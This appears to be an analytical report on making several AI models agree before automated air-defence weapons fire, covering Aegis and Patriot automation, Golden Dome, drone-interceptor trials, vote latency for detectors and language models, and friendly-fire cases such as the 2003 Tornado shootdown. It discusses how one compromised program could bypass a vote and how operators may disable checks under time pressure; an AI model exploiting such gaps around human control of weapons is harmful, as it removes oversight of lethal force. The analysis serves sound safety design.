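A is the size of the window in which the next contact should appear, G is the size of the whole region, and N is the number of contacts the radar gets in that region in one sweep. If the window covers one ten-thousandth of the region and there are 100 contacts, P is about 1 per cent. A contact inside the window then makes a false track about 100 times less likely, and the score rises by 2.

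The required score depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The system is allowed to alert its operators to a false track once a day, wrongly recommend an engagement once in x hours, wrongly fire the ship's close-range gun once in 10x hours, and wrongly launch a missile once in 100x hours. The Navy keeps the value of x secret.

If x were one year, a track would need a score of about 4.9 for the gun and 5.9 for a missile. A track that starts at 1.38 and gains 2 points with each contact would need two more contacts for the gun and three for the missile. On a radar that turns every 5 seconds, this means waiting 10 or 15 seconds. A fire-control radar that measures ten times a second would need less than half a second once it was pointing at the object. With ten times as many stray contacts, each new contact would add only about 1 point, and the missile would need at least five. (These figures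 are illustrative, apart from the starting score.)

Officers choose the required score indirectly, by assigning preset engagement rules to each sector around the ship. The table lists the main entries in a sample rule from Prengaman and colleagues.

| Entry | Missile | Close-range gun | Decoys and deceptive jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity needed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Source of the track | Radar | Radar | Any |
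| Invalid replies to the coded friend-or-foe query | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum speed | 500 knots | 500 knots | Not set |
| Response | Normal | Sensitive | Normal |
| Automation | Automatic | Automatic | Semi-automatic |
| Missiles authorised | 2 | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The "sensitive" setting requires a lower score than "normal", which somewhat raises the risk of a false engagement. The officers choose the setting in advance, when they have time to think. The sample rule doesn't require the system to establish that an object is hostile. Presumably, an unidentified fast object meets the rule for the missile once it has given one invalid reply to the friend-or-foe query. A single decision authorises two missiles, which is a precedent for letting one vote cover both shots.

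Once an automatic engagement begins, a person has little or no time to intervene. The crew controls the system mainly by setting which rules are active, in which sectors and at what sensitivity. In later tests, the system defended an unmanned ship against supersonic targets in fully automatic mode.

The system uses several sensors, but it doesn't require them all to agree. Prengaman and colleagues estimate that a single radar near a coast supports each step of an engagement about 95 per cent of the time, while the ship needs about 99.8 per cent. If either of two independent sensors is enough, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.05², or 99.75 per cent. If the ship had to wait for both, the chance that both work would be 0.95², or about 90 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to models, so requiring more of them to agree prevents some mistaken shots but also some good ones.

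The system also lets a radar crowded by stray echoes take longer to report tracks while the others continue at full speed. This is more like weighing evidence than counting votes. A concurrence rule could similarly let two confident models authorise a shot while a third is still working.

The quality score mainly guards against firing at nothing. It does much less to protect friendly aircraft, because further sweeps of the same radar can confirm that something is there but not whose it is. Prengaman and colleagues treat this as a separate problem that needs better automatic identification. Independent models would probably help more with identification, provided they had different evidence, such as a camera image or a list of flights.

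### Patriot

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Patriot, describes the system's semi-automatic and automatic modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system classifies an object and works out how to engage it, but fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator halts the engagement. The operator can abort the missile in flight in either mode.

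Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been part of a nuclear attack, so it made sense to let the computer run the battle. Patriot works lower down, among airliners, friendly jets and radar clutter, where objects are much easier to misjudge. Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle", meaning they handle unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably.

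The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews turned to it in the 1991 Gulf War because engaging a ballistic missile was too fast and complicated for a person to take part in each step. Hawley's main complaint is that once the mode is on, operators have few chances to influence an engagement without stopping it.

Commanders improvised a human check in 2003, after a Patriot unit had shot down a British jet. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This gave them what Hawley calls a "second look". But an order to ready the launchers now also gave the system permission to fire, and confusion over this contributed to the loss of an American jet soon afterwards. Anyone adding a vote between AI models to an existing weapon would have to check for the same kind of side effect.

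The Air Force then required Patriot units to get its specific authorisation for every shot, even in self-defence, which in Hawley's view effectively removed Patriot from combat in 2003. He says similar restrictions were still in place in 2017, although a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for requesting authorisation to be practical. These rules already make firing depend on outside agreement, with people giving it instead of AI models.

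Hawley also doubts that one operator watching the system is much of a safeguard. People are poor at staying alert through long quiet periods, and a general he worked with described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers an automatic system with a badly trained crew to be fully automatic in practice. This is a reasonable argument for adding a second model, since boredom wouldn't affect it. But a second model could be just as brittle as the first, and crews might watch even less closely if they believed the models were checking each other.

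### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is meant to make Aegis, Patriot and other systems work as one. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said on 11 August 2026 that operators should be able to choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated", according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. He expected them to move further towards full automation as a fight became more dynamic, because events would move faster than humans could.

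Guetlein wants AI to combine military, commercial and some allied sensor data, pick the best interceptor for each threat, help carry out the shot and assess the damage. La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* reports that Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the US and Canadian air defence command, has called for an automated network that can detect threats and respond in milliseconds. That can only refer to computing time, since an interceptor takes far longer to reach its target.

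In September, Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported that senior US military leaders saw a key role for AI in the command system then being developed. According to Defense Daily's October article *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*, Guetlein told a conference in Cleveland on 17 September that a first stage, due by 2028, would protect against an attack by a rogue state or one meant to destroy US leadership, and that the full system would follow by 2035. The article suggests that the 2028 version could be largely the existing interceptors in Alaska, with some Patriot and other batteries added.

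An adjustable setting might give operators fewer options than it appears to. Patriot's automatic mode gives them few points at which to intervene, and a control higher up the chain would not add any unless engineers also changed the battery's software. Interceptors in orbit might be useless against a missile whose engines are still burning unless they are almost fully automated. Guetlein has not committed to buying these interceptors, and the companies competing to build them have passed only the first of four tests.

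Requiring several models to agree would matter most near the fully automated end of Guetlein's range, where no person approves each shot. Operators would move toward that end because they were short of time, so they would also be most tempted to switch the requirement off there. Changing the setting could affect far more weapons than a captain's choice on one ship, which is a reason to ask who may change it and whether one person should be able to do so alone.

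### Defence against drones

The recent public test that comes closest to a concurrence rule is from Intelic, a software company in Amsterdam. Military Times' *Dutch firm uses AI to help drone systems ‘talk’ on Ukraine’s battlefield* (2026) describes the trial, held in late September at a disused Dutch airbase. Intelic's Nexus software combined data from several radars, sensors and cameras made by other companies and identified an object as an attacking drone. A reconnaissance drone then confirmed this by image recognition. A person decided to launch a fast, AI-guided interceptor drone, which hit the mock target.

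The chief executive, Maurits Korthals Altes, said the process could be fully autonomous. He also said that a commander facing a jet-powered drone sometimes has only a few seconds to decide, and that a person steering manually is unlikely to hit a target moving that fast.

The second drone adds a different kind of evidence, but it has to get close enough to see the target. Suppose its camera can recognise a drone at 500 metres, and it flies towards the target at 50 metres a second from 2 kilometres away. A jet-powered drone approaching at 150 metres a second comes within camera range after 7.5 seconds, which is more than a third of the 20 seconds of slack calculated earlier. A propeller drone approaching at 50 metres a second takes 15 of its 80 seconds of slack. If the reconnaissance drone starts behind a fast attacker, it may never catch up. Faster computers would not reduce these delays,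 because they are flight time.

The whole arrangement could still be quicker than what it replaces. In Ukraine, people can spend several minutes communicating between detecting a drone and trying to shoot it down, according to Intelic engineer Anika Kempter, quoted by LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site that credits Reuters for its account of the trial. If software removes those minutes, a 10-second confirmation still leaves the defenders better off. They would be even better off without the confirmation, so the time saved does not by itself ensure that the confirmation is kept.

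Nexus could in principle host a vote among models from several developers. IO+'s *Intelic AI rewrites rules of drone warfare with unified command* (2025) describes it as a common layer that controls drones from different makers and lets AI companies add their own modules. But if Nexus also counted the votes and sent the launch command, and nobody checked it, anyone who corrupted it could ignore the result, and using separately built models would offer little protection.

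Another Dutch company, Fiducial, makes software that guides interceptor drones to long-range attack drones such as the Shahed, which flies at about 200 kilometres an hour. In IO+'s *Fiducial brings frontline-tested autonomy to counter-drone fight* (2025), its chief executive, Andreas Verbruggen, said the software had detected, pursued and closed in on targets by day and night. In several test runs, it reached the interception point before the human pilot could react. The company chooses to keep an operator involved, though Verbruggen said this was not necessary. These are the company's own claims, and it has a commercial interest in making them.

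Verbruggen said that Fiducial's guidance does not use AI, so a target with a new shape or speed would not require retraining. That makes it an interesting candidate for one of the votes, because it should fail in different circumstances from a trained image classifier. But the guidance runs on cheap computer boards, and a cheap interceptor may not have room for several large models. It may also be unable to reach models elsewhere, because jamming often cuts communications near the front. For such a weapon, any agreement that depends on a radio link would probably have to come before launch.

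### Jamming and decoys

Electronic defences already work automatically too. Prengaman and colleagues list the release of decoys among the actions that the Ship Self-Defense System may take by itself. Yet their sample rule puts decoys and deceptive jamming in semi-automatic mode and the missile and gun in automatic. One sample rule is little evidence of normal practice, but it shows that officers can require more human approval for the less destructive response. They might do so because a decoy that draws a missile away from one ship could send it towards another.

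Delaying these defences can make a ship more vulnerable. In a worked example by Prengaman and colleagues, two missiles attack a ship that has time to fire two interceptors, each with an 80 per cent chance of success. The ship has a 64 per cent chance of stopping both missiles. If it first uses decoys that each have a 60 per cent chance of diverting a missile, that chance rises to 92 per cent. The ship would lose this added protection if a vote finished too late for it to use the decoys.

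A conventional automated jammer has a preset library of known signals and the techniques that work against them. It matches each signal it receives to an entry and jams it with the corresponding technique. A person can restrict the library, require approval before transmission or turn the transmitter off. Models could therefore vote on each pairing of signal and technique long before a mission, when a few extra minutes would not delay the jamming.

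A jammer that learns would try a response to an unfamiliar radar, observe the effect and adjust. The models could not vote in advance on a technique the jammer had not yet devised, but they could agree on limits, such as frequencies it must not jam, and vote again only if it needed to go beyond them. Very little public information exists about how learning jammers behave in service or what their operators can stop. But a mistaken transmission usually does less lasting harm than a missile fired by mistake, and it ends when someone switches the jammer off, so requiring several models to agree may prevent the least harm here for each second of delay.

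### Four places to require agreement

Several models could have to agree before a ship or battery enters automatic mode, or before a new preset engagement rule takes effect. In calm conditions, this vote would use none of the time available to respond to an attack, because it would happen minutes or hours beforehand. It would stop one compromised program from switching a whole force to automatic, but it would not stop a compromised program from choosing a bad target once the mode was on. If an attack began while the system was still in semi-automatic mode, the vote to switch would use up response time like any other vote. Experience with Patriot's launchers also shows that a change that looks preparatory can amount to a decision to fire.

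The models could vote on what an object is at the identification stage, while the sensors are still tracking it. If the radar needs another 10 or 15 seconds to raise a track's quality score, a simultaneous vote may add no delay. Intelic's trial checked the target at this stage. However, the vote has to be able to stop the weapon from firing. Under the Navy's sample rule, a ship may fire on an unidentified object, so a failed vote that left the object unidentified would not prevent the shot. The rule would have to require a positive identification as hostile, which would leave the ship exposed to missiles that the models did not recognise.

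If the vote takes place at permission to fire, the models replace or join the person who approves each engagement in semi-automatic mode. This is a full concurrence rule, since no single model can complete an engagement, but each second of voting uses up a second of the slack. The models may have to vote again for every target and every further shot, unless one approval covers several missiles. The order to fire must also pass through something that a single compromised program cannot bypass, such as a firing circuit that stays open until enough separate approvals arrive.

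The weapon could launch on one model's decision while the others vote during its flight, and abort if they disagree. Patriot operators can already abort a missile. The abort window is the time after launch in which an interceptor can still be diverted or destroyed. In the earlier example of the supersonic sea-skimming missile, the first interceptor flies for about 12 seconds if it launches without waiting for a vote. If an abort takes 2 seconds to carry out, the models have about 10 seconds to answer, and the ship keeps its chance of a second shot. If the models vote before each launch instead, the ship loses the second shot after 3.4 seconds of voting.

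If the models vote while an interceptor is in flight, the interceptor is lost whenever they reject the shot, and the vote depends on a link that an enemy may be jamming. Voting after launch also protects less against misuse, because one model can launch and the shot goes ahead unless an abort command gets through. Shells cannot be called back after a gun fires, so the models must finish any vote before then.

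## How long several models take to agree

A concurrence rule adds time in four places. The system has to send the data to every model, wait for the last vote it needs, compare the votes and sometimes resolve a disagreement. The average delay is:

T = T(share) + T(vote) + T(compare) + d × T(resolve)

Here d is the fraction of engagements in which the models disagree and the system tries to resolve the disagreement instead of holding fire. It might do so through a debate between the models, another look at the object or a call to a person.

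Suppose sharing the data takes 0.05 seconds, voting takes 1 second and comparing takes 0.01 seconds. The models disagree in 5 per cent of engagements, and resolving a disagreement takes 20 seconds. The average delay is about 2.1 seconds, but 95 per cent of engagements take about 1.1 seconds and the rest take about 21. A supersonic sea-skimming missile leaves about 20 seconds of slack at best, so a system whose average delay is well within that limit would still run out of time in 5 per cent of engagements. Models also probably disagree most about ambiguous objects, so the disagreement rate, d, could be much higher in a confused battle than in tests.

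### Sharing the data and comparing the votes

A radar track is only a few numbers, so sending it takes almost no time. But an uncompressed colour frame from a 1920 × 1080 camera is about 6.2 megabytes, which takes 0.05 seconds to send over a gigabit cable and 5 seconds over a 10-megabit radio link. Compressing the frame to a twentieth of its size cuts the radio time to 0.25 seconds, but may blur a distant drone that is only a few pixels wide. If the models run in a distant data centre and the link goes through a geostationary satellite, the signal's travel time adds about half a second to each round trip, however small the message.

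The models should all receive the same snapshot, or they may disagree only because their data comes from different moments. A slow model's vote is also based on old information. A missile flying at 850 metres a second travels 8.5 kilometres while a model takes 10 seconds to produce an answer.

Counting the votes takes microseconds. Each vote should carry a digital signature so that an intruder cannot forge votes, and checking a signature normally takes less than a millisecond. Votes are harder to compare when the models are assessing a swarm of drones. If each model numbers the drones for itself, the system has to work out which numbers refer to the same drone. It can avoid this by numbering the drones before it shares the data, but then every model depends on the program that told them apart. Language models also need to answer in a fixed form, such as "approve" or "refuse", because free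 text would need another model to interpret it.

### Waiting for the last vote

Tail latency is the delay of the slowest few responses. It matters more as more votes are required, because one slow model can hold up the engagement.

Suppose each of three models independently misses a deadline 1 per cent of the time. If all three must answer, the chance that at least one is late is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. If any two are enough, the system misses the deadline only when two or more models are late. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent. Requiring two of the three is therefore about 100 times less likely to cause a missed deadline than requiring all three, and about 30 times less likely than relying on a single model.

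The average wait follows a similar pattern if response times are exponentially distributed, a common textbook assumption. Under this assumption, most answers come quickly, a few come very late, and a model that has been running for a while is no closer to finishing than when it started. With three models running, the first answer arrives after a third of one model's average time, because any of the three can supply it. The second takes another half of that average, because two models are still running, and the third takes another full average. Waiting for two of the three therefore takes 1/3 + 1/2, or about 0.83, times one model's average, and waiting for all three takes about 1.83 times.

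The table extends these calculations to other quorums. The last two columns are multiples of one model's average time.

| Quorum | Chance of missing a deadline that each model misses 1% of the time | Average wait | Wait that covers 99% of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1.00 | 4.6 |
| 2 of 2 | 2% | 1.50 | 5.3 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.83 | 2.8 |
| 3 of 3 | 3% | 1.83 | 5.7 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.78 | 2.2 |

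A majority quorum can be faster than one model because the system can decide without the slowest model if enough of the others agree. These figures measure the wait for enough answers, but a weapon needs enough approvals to fire. If the first two of three models disagree, the system has to wait for the third to decide. If that happens in one engagement out of ten, the average wait under 2 of 3 rises from 0.83 to 0.93. Under a unanimity rule, the first refusal ends the vote, so refusing a shot can take less time than approving one.

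### Delays with a common cause

The advantage of a majority depends heavily on the delays being independent. If half of those late answers come from a shared network that stalls once in 200 engagements and delays all three models, unanimity misses the deadline about 2 per cent of the time. This is slightly less often than before, because the late answers tend to coincide. The 2 of 3 quorum misses it about 0.5 per cent of the time, 17 times the 0.03 per cent rate with independent delays. Adding a fourth or fifth model on the same network would hardly help.

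*Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (2026), a study of debating language models, reports response times for two models on a shared commercial-style service. A model with 70 billion parameters typically took 39 seconds to answer in one test and 228 seconds in another. Between the same two tests, a second model slowed from 0.7 seconds to 1.5. A heavy load on the service would explain both changes, but two tests are too few to establish the cause, and one of them timed only three requests in sequence. Later, a single debate on the slower model had not finished after 35 minutes.

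Sharing a processor causes a more predictable delay. If three equally fast models take turns on one chip, the third answer takes three times as long to arrive as the first. The quorum formula doesn't apply in this case because it assumes that the models run at the same time.

An attack can also slow the models by increasing their load. If ten drones arrive together, three models receive a total of thirty requests within a few seconds. On the shared service, eight simultaneous requests raised the faster model's typical response time from about 1.5 seconds to 1.9, which is tolerable. The increase could be much larger on a small military computer that is already close to its limit, so engineers would need to time the vote during a simulated raid as well as under light load.

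### Small detectors on field hardware

Detectors that find and label objects in pictures are fast enough for almost any engagement. In *Input Resolution Matters*, Zhang, Machida and Carnevali (2026) timed a small detector called YOLOv11n on a Jetson Orin NX, a compact Nvidia computer for robots and drones. With pictures 640 pixels square, the detector took about 26 milliseconds on average: 2 to prepare the picture, 21 to run the network and 3 to clean up the results.

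The spread around that average was only about 2 milliseconds, so the exponential assumption fits this kind of model badly, and a normal distribution fits much better. If three such detectors ran independently on separate boards, the slowest would answer after about 28 milliseconds on average. Waiting for all three would take about 1.06 times as long as waiting for one, compared with 1.83 times under the exponential assumption. Tail latency is therefore mainly a problem for larger models and busy networks.

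Other measurements are in the same range. *Resource-Constrained UAV-Based Weed Detection for Site-Specific Management on Edge Devices* (2026) reports that most of the farm-drone detectors it tested took 10 to 20 milliseconds on the powerful Jetson AGX Orin and roughly 25 to 80 on the cheaper Orin Nano. In *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026), a detector designed for small objects in aerial pictures took 41 milliseconds on the Nano, compared with 31 for the standard model it was based on, because finding small objects requires processing a finer grid.

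Distant drones are exactly such small objects, and this raises the cost. In *SDG-Track* (2025), a study of tracking drones from an Orin Nano, the smallest detector processed about 121 standard pictures a second but only 24 at the camera's full resolution. The time for each picture therefore rose from about 8 milliseconds to 42. A larger version slowed from 20 milliseconds to about 150, and the largest needed more than the board's 8 gigabytes of memory. (The smallest detector's 8 milliseconds is well below what Zhang and colleagues measured for the same model on a stronger board, probably because the two teams prepared the software differently or timed different steps.)

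Running three of the larger detectors one after another on a single Nano would take about 0.45 seconds at full resolution, if they fitted in its memory. That is a small part of the 5 seconds available against a quadcopter that appears at 300 metres, but it would be too slow to defend a vehicle against a rocket-propelled grenade, which leaves about 0.15 seconds.

### Large language models

A language model's response time depends mostly on how much it reasons before it answers. Developers let users adjust the amount of reasoning, which can run to thousands of words. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* reports the time to the first word or word fragment of the answer, including any time spent reasoning. A vote would take about that long, since "approve" or "refuse" is a very short answer. The table gives times from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* as of the end of October 2026.

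| Model | Low reasoning | Medium | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 1.4 s | 2.3 s | 9.7 s | 233 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.0 s | 3.8 s | 38 s | 237 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.3 s | 3.4 s | 10 s | 411 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.7 s | 13 s | 31 s | 644 s |

GPT-6.1 Terra starts its answer in about 1 second with reasoning switched off, but models are less capable when they reason less. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 57 on its general intelligence index at maximum reasoning and 43 at low, and gives Terra 30 without reasoning. None of the index's tasks involves deciding whether to fire on a radar track, so performance on that decision might not fall by the same amount. The decision might need little reasoning, or it might be the sort of unusual case in which reasoning helps most.

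The quorum matters a great deal when the models' speeds differ this much. Suppose a system asks GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium reasoning and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high. The leaderboard lists 104 seconds for Gemini at that setting. If each model takes its listed time, two answers arrive within 13 seconds and the third takes another minute and a half. A subsonic sea-skimming missile leaves about 75 seconds. The designer could turn Gemini's reasoning down, if the model allows it, or accept that its vote will almost never count.

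Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran an experiment that resembles a vote. It switched reasoning off, sent several models long documents and told them to reply with the single word "OK". The shortest prompts were about 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. At that length, Epoch's fitted curves give a response time of about 1 second for GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.8 seconds for Claude Opus 5. Extending the curves to very short prompts suggests a minimum of roughly 0.5 to 1.8 seconds, though Epoch didn't test prompts that short. At around 100,000 tokens, another 10,000 add between 0.07 and 0.22 seconds, so giving a model the complete rules of engagement would add little time.

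Epoch suspects that much of the variation between identical requests came from queues and routing in the companies' services. An armed force with its own servers could reduce that variation. It might also have to use smaller models, because a ship or a missile battery has limited space and power and cannot rely on a link to a data centre. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives response times of 0.3 to 1 second for small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on local data-centre processors. Reasoning models took 3 to 15 seconds even on a low setting.

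### Models that debate

When models disagree, a system can show each one the others' arguments and ask it to reconsider, which researchers call a debate. Debate is slow because each round can start only after the previous one ends, so adding processors does not remove the delay.

In *Beyond Single Models*, Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025) had three small language models debate whether an instruction to a robot was ambiguous. One model led by proposing an answer. The other two each agreed or objected, and the leader then revised its proposal, for up to five rounds. The debates took between 22.5 and 28.1 seconds on average, depending on which model led. Some never reached agreement. The paper gives two conflicting ranges for how often this happened, one from about 2 to 33 per cent of debates and the other from 10 to 18 per cent. On either range, a weapon would often need its timeout default.

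Debate did not reliably improve the answers either. The weakest models improved when they led a debate, one of them rising from 28 to 77 per cent correct. But the best model fell from 80 per cent correct by itself to 48 per cent when it led a debate. Requiring three models to agree could therefore take 28 seconds and lead a good model to abandon a correct answer.

Other tests had similar results. In *MADRA* (2025), models debated whether a household-style robot task was dangerous. They usually settled within three rounds and took 10 to 15 seconds, which the paper considers acceptable for robots. *MADIAVE* (2025), which has models extract product details from shopping listings, found that a second round made the process take 1.8 to 2.6 times as long and raised accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points. It recommends stopping after one round unless a case needs more. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026)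 used 23 small models to compare debate with a simple vote among nine answers from one model. Debate took about 1.6 times as long and was no more accurate.

Most of these models are now old or small, and faster ones exist. One on the leaderboard, Celeris-1, produces 500 tokens in 0.84 seconds. At that speed, three rounds in which a leader speaks and the others reply would take about 5 seconds. Artificial Analysis gives no intelligence score for Celeris-1, so it is hard to say how good that discussion would be. On present evidence, a system that has to settle a disagreement quickly would do better to count the votes already cast than to start a discussion.

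The next table compares the measured times with the slack for several threats. The comparison is calculated from typical values, and a system would need some margin for slow responses.

| How the models decide | Time | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Small detectors on separate boards | 0.01–0.15 s | Nearly every engagement, though the slow end is too slow for a grenade fired at a vehicle |
| Small language models on local processors | 0.3–1 s | Leaves time for a second shot at a supersonic sea-skimming missile |
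| Large language models, low reasoning or none | 1–5 s | One shot at a supersonic missile; the fastest also leave time for a second |
| Large language models, high reasoning | 10–104 s | A lone propeller drone or a subsonic missile, except at the slow end |
| Debate | 10–28 s | A lone propeller drone or a subsonic missile |
| Large language models, maximum reasoning | 4–11 minutes | Some long ballistic flights, and votes that finish before an attack |

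### A Pentagon limit of five seconds

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the US armed forces, published a request for AI software that combines radar, satellite pictures, live video and intelligence reports into a current picture of missile and space threats. The request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, allows at most 5 seconds, and preferably no more than 2, between the arrival of data and its appearance on a display or in answer to a query. DIU also favours suppliers who can show that they stay under 2 seconds when data arrive at their peak rate of about 5 gigabytes a minute.

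This limit applies to analysis software, and DIU does not present it as a limit on decisions to fire. But the software must pass its results directly to other machines, and DIU wants it to support automated workflows as well as human analysts. In *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, Peck (2026) connects the request to the shortage of expensive interceptors such as Patriot's, which forces operators to decide quickly where to use them.

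If voting models had to work within the same 5 seconds, small detectors would finish easily, and large language models would finish only if they did little or no reasoning. Debates like those researchers have timed would take too long. If the models instead voted after the picture was finished, the voting time would add to the analysis time. Five seconds of analysis and a 4-second vote would use 9 of the 30 seconds that Lamb allows for identifying a long-range missile while its engines burn.

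### Independent evidence takes longer than computing

The measured times for agreement are short. Three small detectors can vote on a track in well under a tenth of a second. But a vote among models that share one radar or camera does little to catch a decoy, and better evidence usually takes seconds to gather.

On a camera that spreads 1,920 pixels across a 20-degree field of view, a drone with a 2.5-metre wingspan covers about 7 pixels at 2 kilometres and about 27 at 500 metres. The system can get more pixels by waiting for the drone to come closer, but not by adding models. At 50 metres a second, the drone takes 30 seconds to cover that distance, which uses up 30 of the roughly 80 seconds of slack. A zoom lens gets the detail sooner, but it takes time to point and covers only one part of the sky.

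The delay formula can include this waiting. Each model's vote arrives after E + C seconds, where E is the time until its evidence is available and C is its computing time. For the detectors above, C is a few hundredths of a second. E depends on where the evidence comes from:

| Evidence | Time before a model can use it |
|---|---|
| List of the base's own flights | Milliseconds, if the list is up to date |
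| Coded friend-or-foe query | A fraction of a second |
| Another sweep of a rotating radar | About 5 s |
| Camera that sees a supersonic sea-skimming missile later than the radar does | About 5 s |
| Reconnaissance drone that flies out to look | 7.5–15 s in the example based on Intelic's trial |

The first two entries take little time and come from a different source than the radar track, so they are the obvious candidates for an extra vote. But a list of flights does not include an airliner that has strayed off course, and a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder gives no valid reply. Another sweep of the same radar is only partly independent.

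Suppose two models read the radar track and answer in 0.03 seconds, while a third waits 5 seconds for the camera. Under a quorum of 2 of 3, the two radar models can always authorise the shot before the camera model has received an image. The calculation that makes a majority so fast assumes that all votes are equally valuable, but here the slow vote is the valuable one. The designer could require the camera model's approval or count the two radar models as a single vote, but either change would bring back the 5-second wait.

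There is no wait for evidence when different sensors have been tracking the object from the start. A fleet with a radar aircraft overhead, or a battery with several cameras, already has the evidence when the models vote. So for many engagements, buying and placing more sensors would reduce the time needed for agreement more than buying faster computers would.

### Why flight-control computers can vote in milliseconds

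Aircraft and spacecraft have used voting computers for decades. On the Space Shuttle, four computers ran the same program and sent separate commands to the hydraulic actuators, where three good commands could overpower a faulty one. The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each containing processors from three manufacturers.

In a typical cycle, the computers exchange their sensor readings and settle on one value for each measurement, often the middle one. Each computer then calculates how far to move the rudder or elevator, and the system uses the middle result. If two computers calculate 3.1 and 3.2 degrees and a faulty one calculates 9, the elevator moves 3.2 degrees. The cycle repeats many times a second on a fixed schedule over dedicated wiring, without waiting for late votes or adding discussion to resolve disagreements. If a computer repeatedly misses its turn or strays too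 far from the others, they ignore it.

This works because a known formula gives the right answer. Healthy computers with the same readings should produce almost identical results, so a large difference means something has broken. Two AI models, however, can both work as their developers intended and still label the same object differently. Taking the middle value also doesn't help when the only options are to fire or hold. A wrong elevator command lasting one cycle moves the aircraft very little before the next cycle corrects it, but a missile launch cannot be undone.

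Flight computers also gain speed by giving up some independence. The Shuttle's four voting computers ran the same program, so they shared its bugs. A fifth computer ran separate software from a different contractor, but it did not vote, and the crew had to switch to it by hand. Synchronizing it with the other four was also difficult, and in April 1981 a small timing mismatch delayed the Shuttle's first launch by two days. Under a concurrence rule, models that differ as much as the Shuttle's two programs must vote as quickly as its four identical computers did.

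Voting among aircraft systems can also fail when the sensor readings are wrong. In November 2014, two of the three sensors that measure the angle of the airflow froze in nearly the same position on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao. The flight computers used the two matching readings, rejected the one from the working sensor, and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew levelled it.

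## Incidents that show the cost of acting too soon and too late

Air-defence crews have several times shot down friendly aircraft on bad evidence, much as the computers on the Airbus near Bilbao acted on readings from two frozen sensors. No concurrence rule applied in any of these cases. But investigators recorded much of what the crews' machines displayed and what the crews could have learned from other people or instruments nearby, and sometimes how long they had to decide. These records are enough to judge roughly whether a second model would have prevented the shot.

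### The Tornado and the missing reply

On the night of 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The best public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions, was coming straight at them. The battery sent a coded friend-or-foe query and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

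The computer had applied its criteria for recognising missiles as written. These criteria, which included flight profile and other characteristics, were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began to descend towards the airfield. The Board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

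The missing reply was already one of the criteria for calling the object a missile, so it was not a second piece of evidence. The Board attributed the missing reply to a fault in the Tornado's transponder, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had tested the encrypted mode before the engines started and found it working, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported nothing wrong. However, the Board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission.

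All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted mode, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment. The Board considered this a contributory factor. If the power failure disabled the entire transponder, however, it would not have replied in the simpler mode either.

Battalion headquarters had better information, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

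According to the Board, the crew had "about one minute" to decide. A 2026 policy article says they had under ten seconds. The Board's figure deserves more trust because its members had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from American witnesses. Under a concurrence rule, ten seconds would be enough for small detectors or quick language models to vote, while a minute would also allow the 10-to-28-second debates that researchers have timed.

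Suppose the battery had needed approval from two of three models: one judging the flight profile, one checking the friend-or-foe reply, and one comparing the track with the routes of returning aircraft. The profile model would have approved, since the Tornado fitted the criteria. The reply model would have received no reply, which could mean an enemy or a fault. The route model would have had no live data, because the battery had no data link. The result would therefore have depended on whether the designers treated missing information as approval or refusal. But the Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for a return to its base. Somebody could have loaded those in advance, which would have given the route model grounds to refuse even without a link.

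Three models that all judged the flight profile by the same broad criteria would have agreed to fire within a tenth of a second. A slower vote might have saved the aircraft through the delay alone. The Board found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Board did not say how long that would have taken, and waiting is dangerous when the missile is real. An anti-radiation missile travelling at an illustrative 700 metres a second covers 7 kilometres in ten seconds. The crew did have a minute, but according to the Ministry of Defence summary they had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

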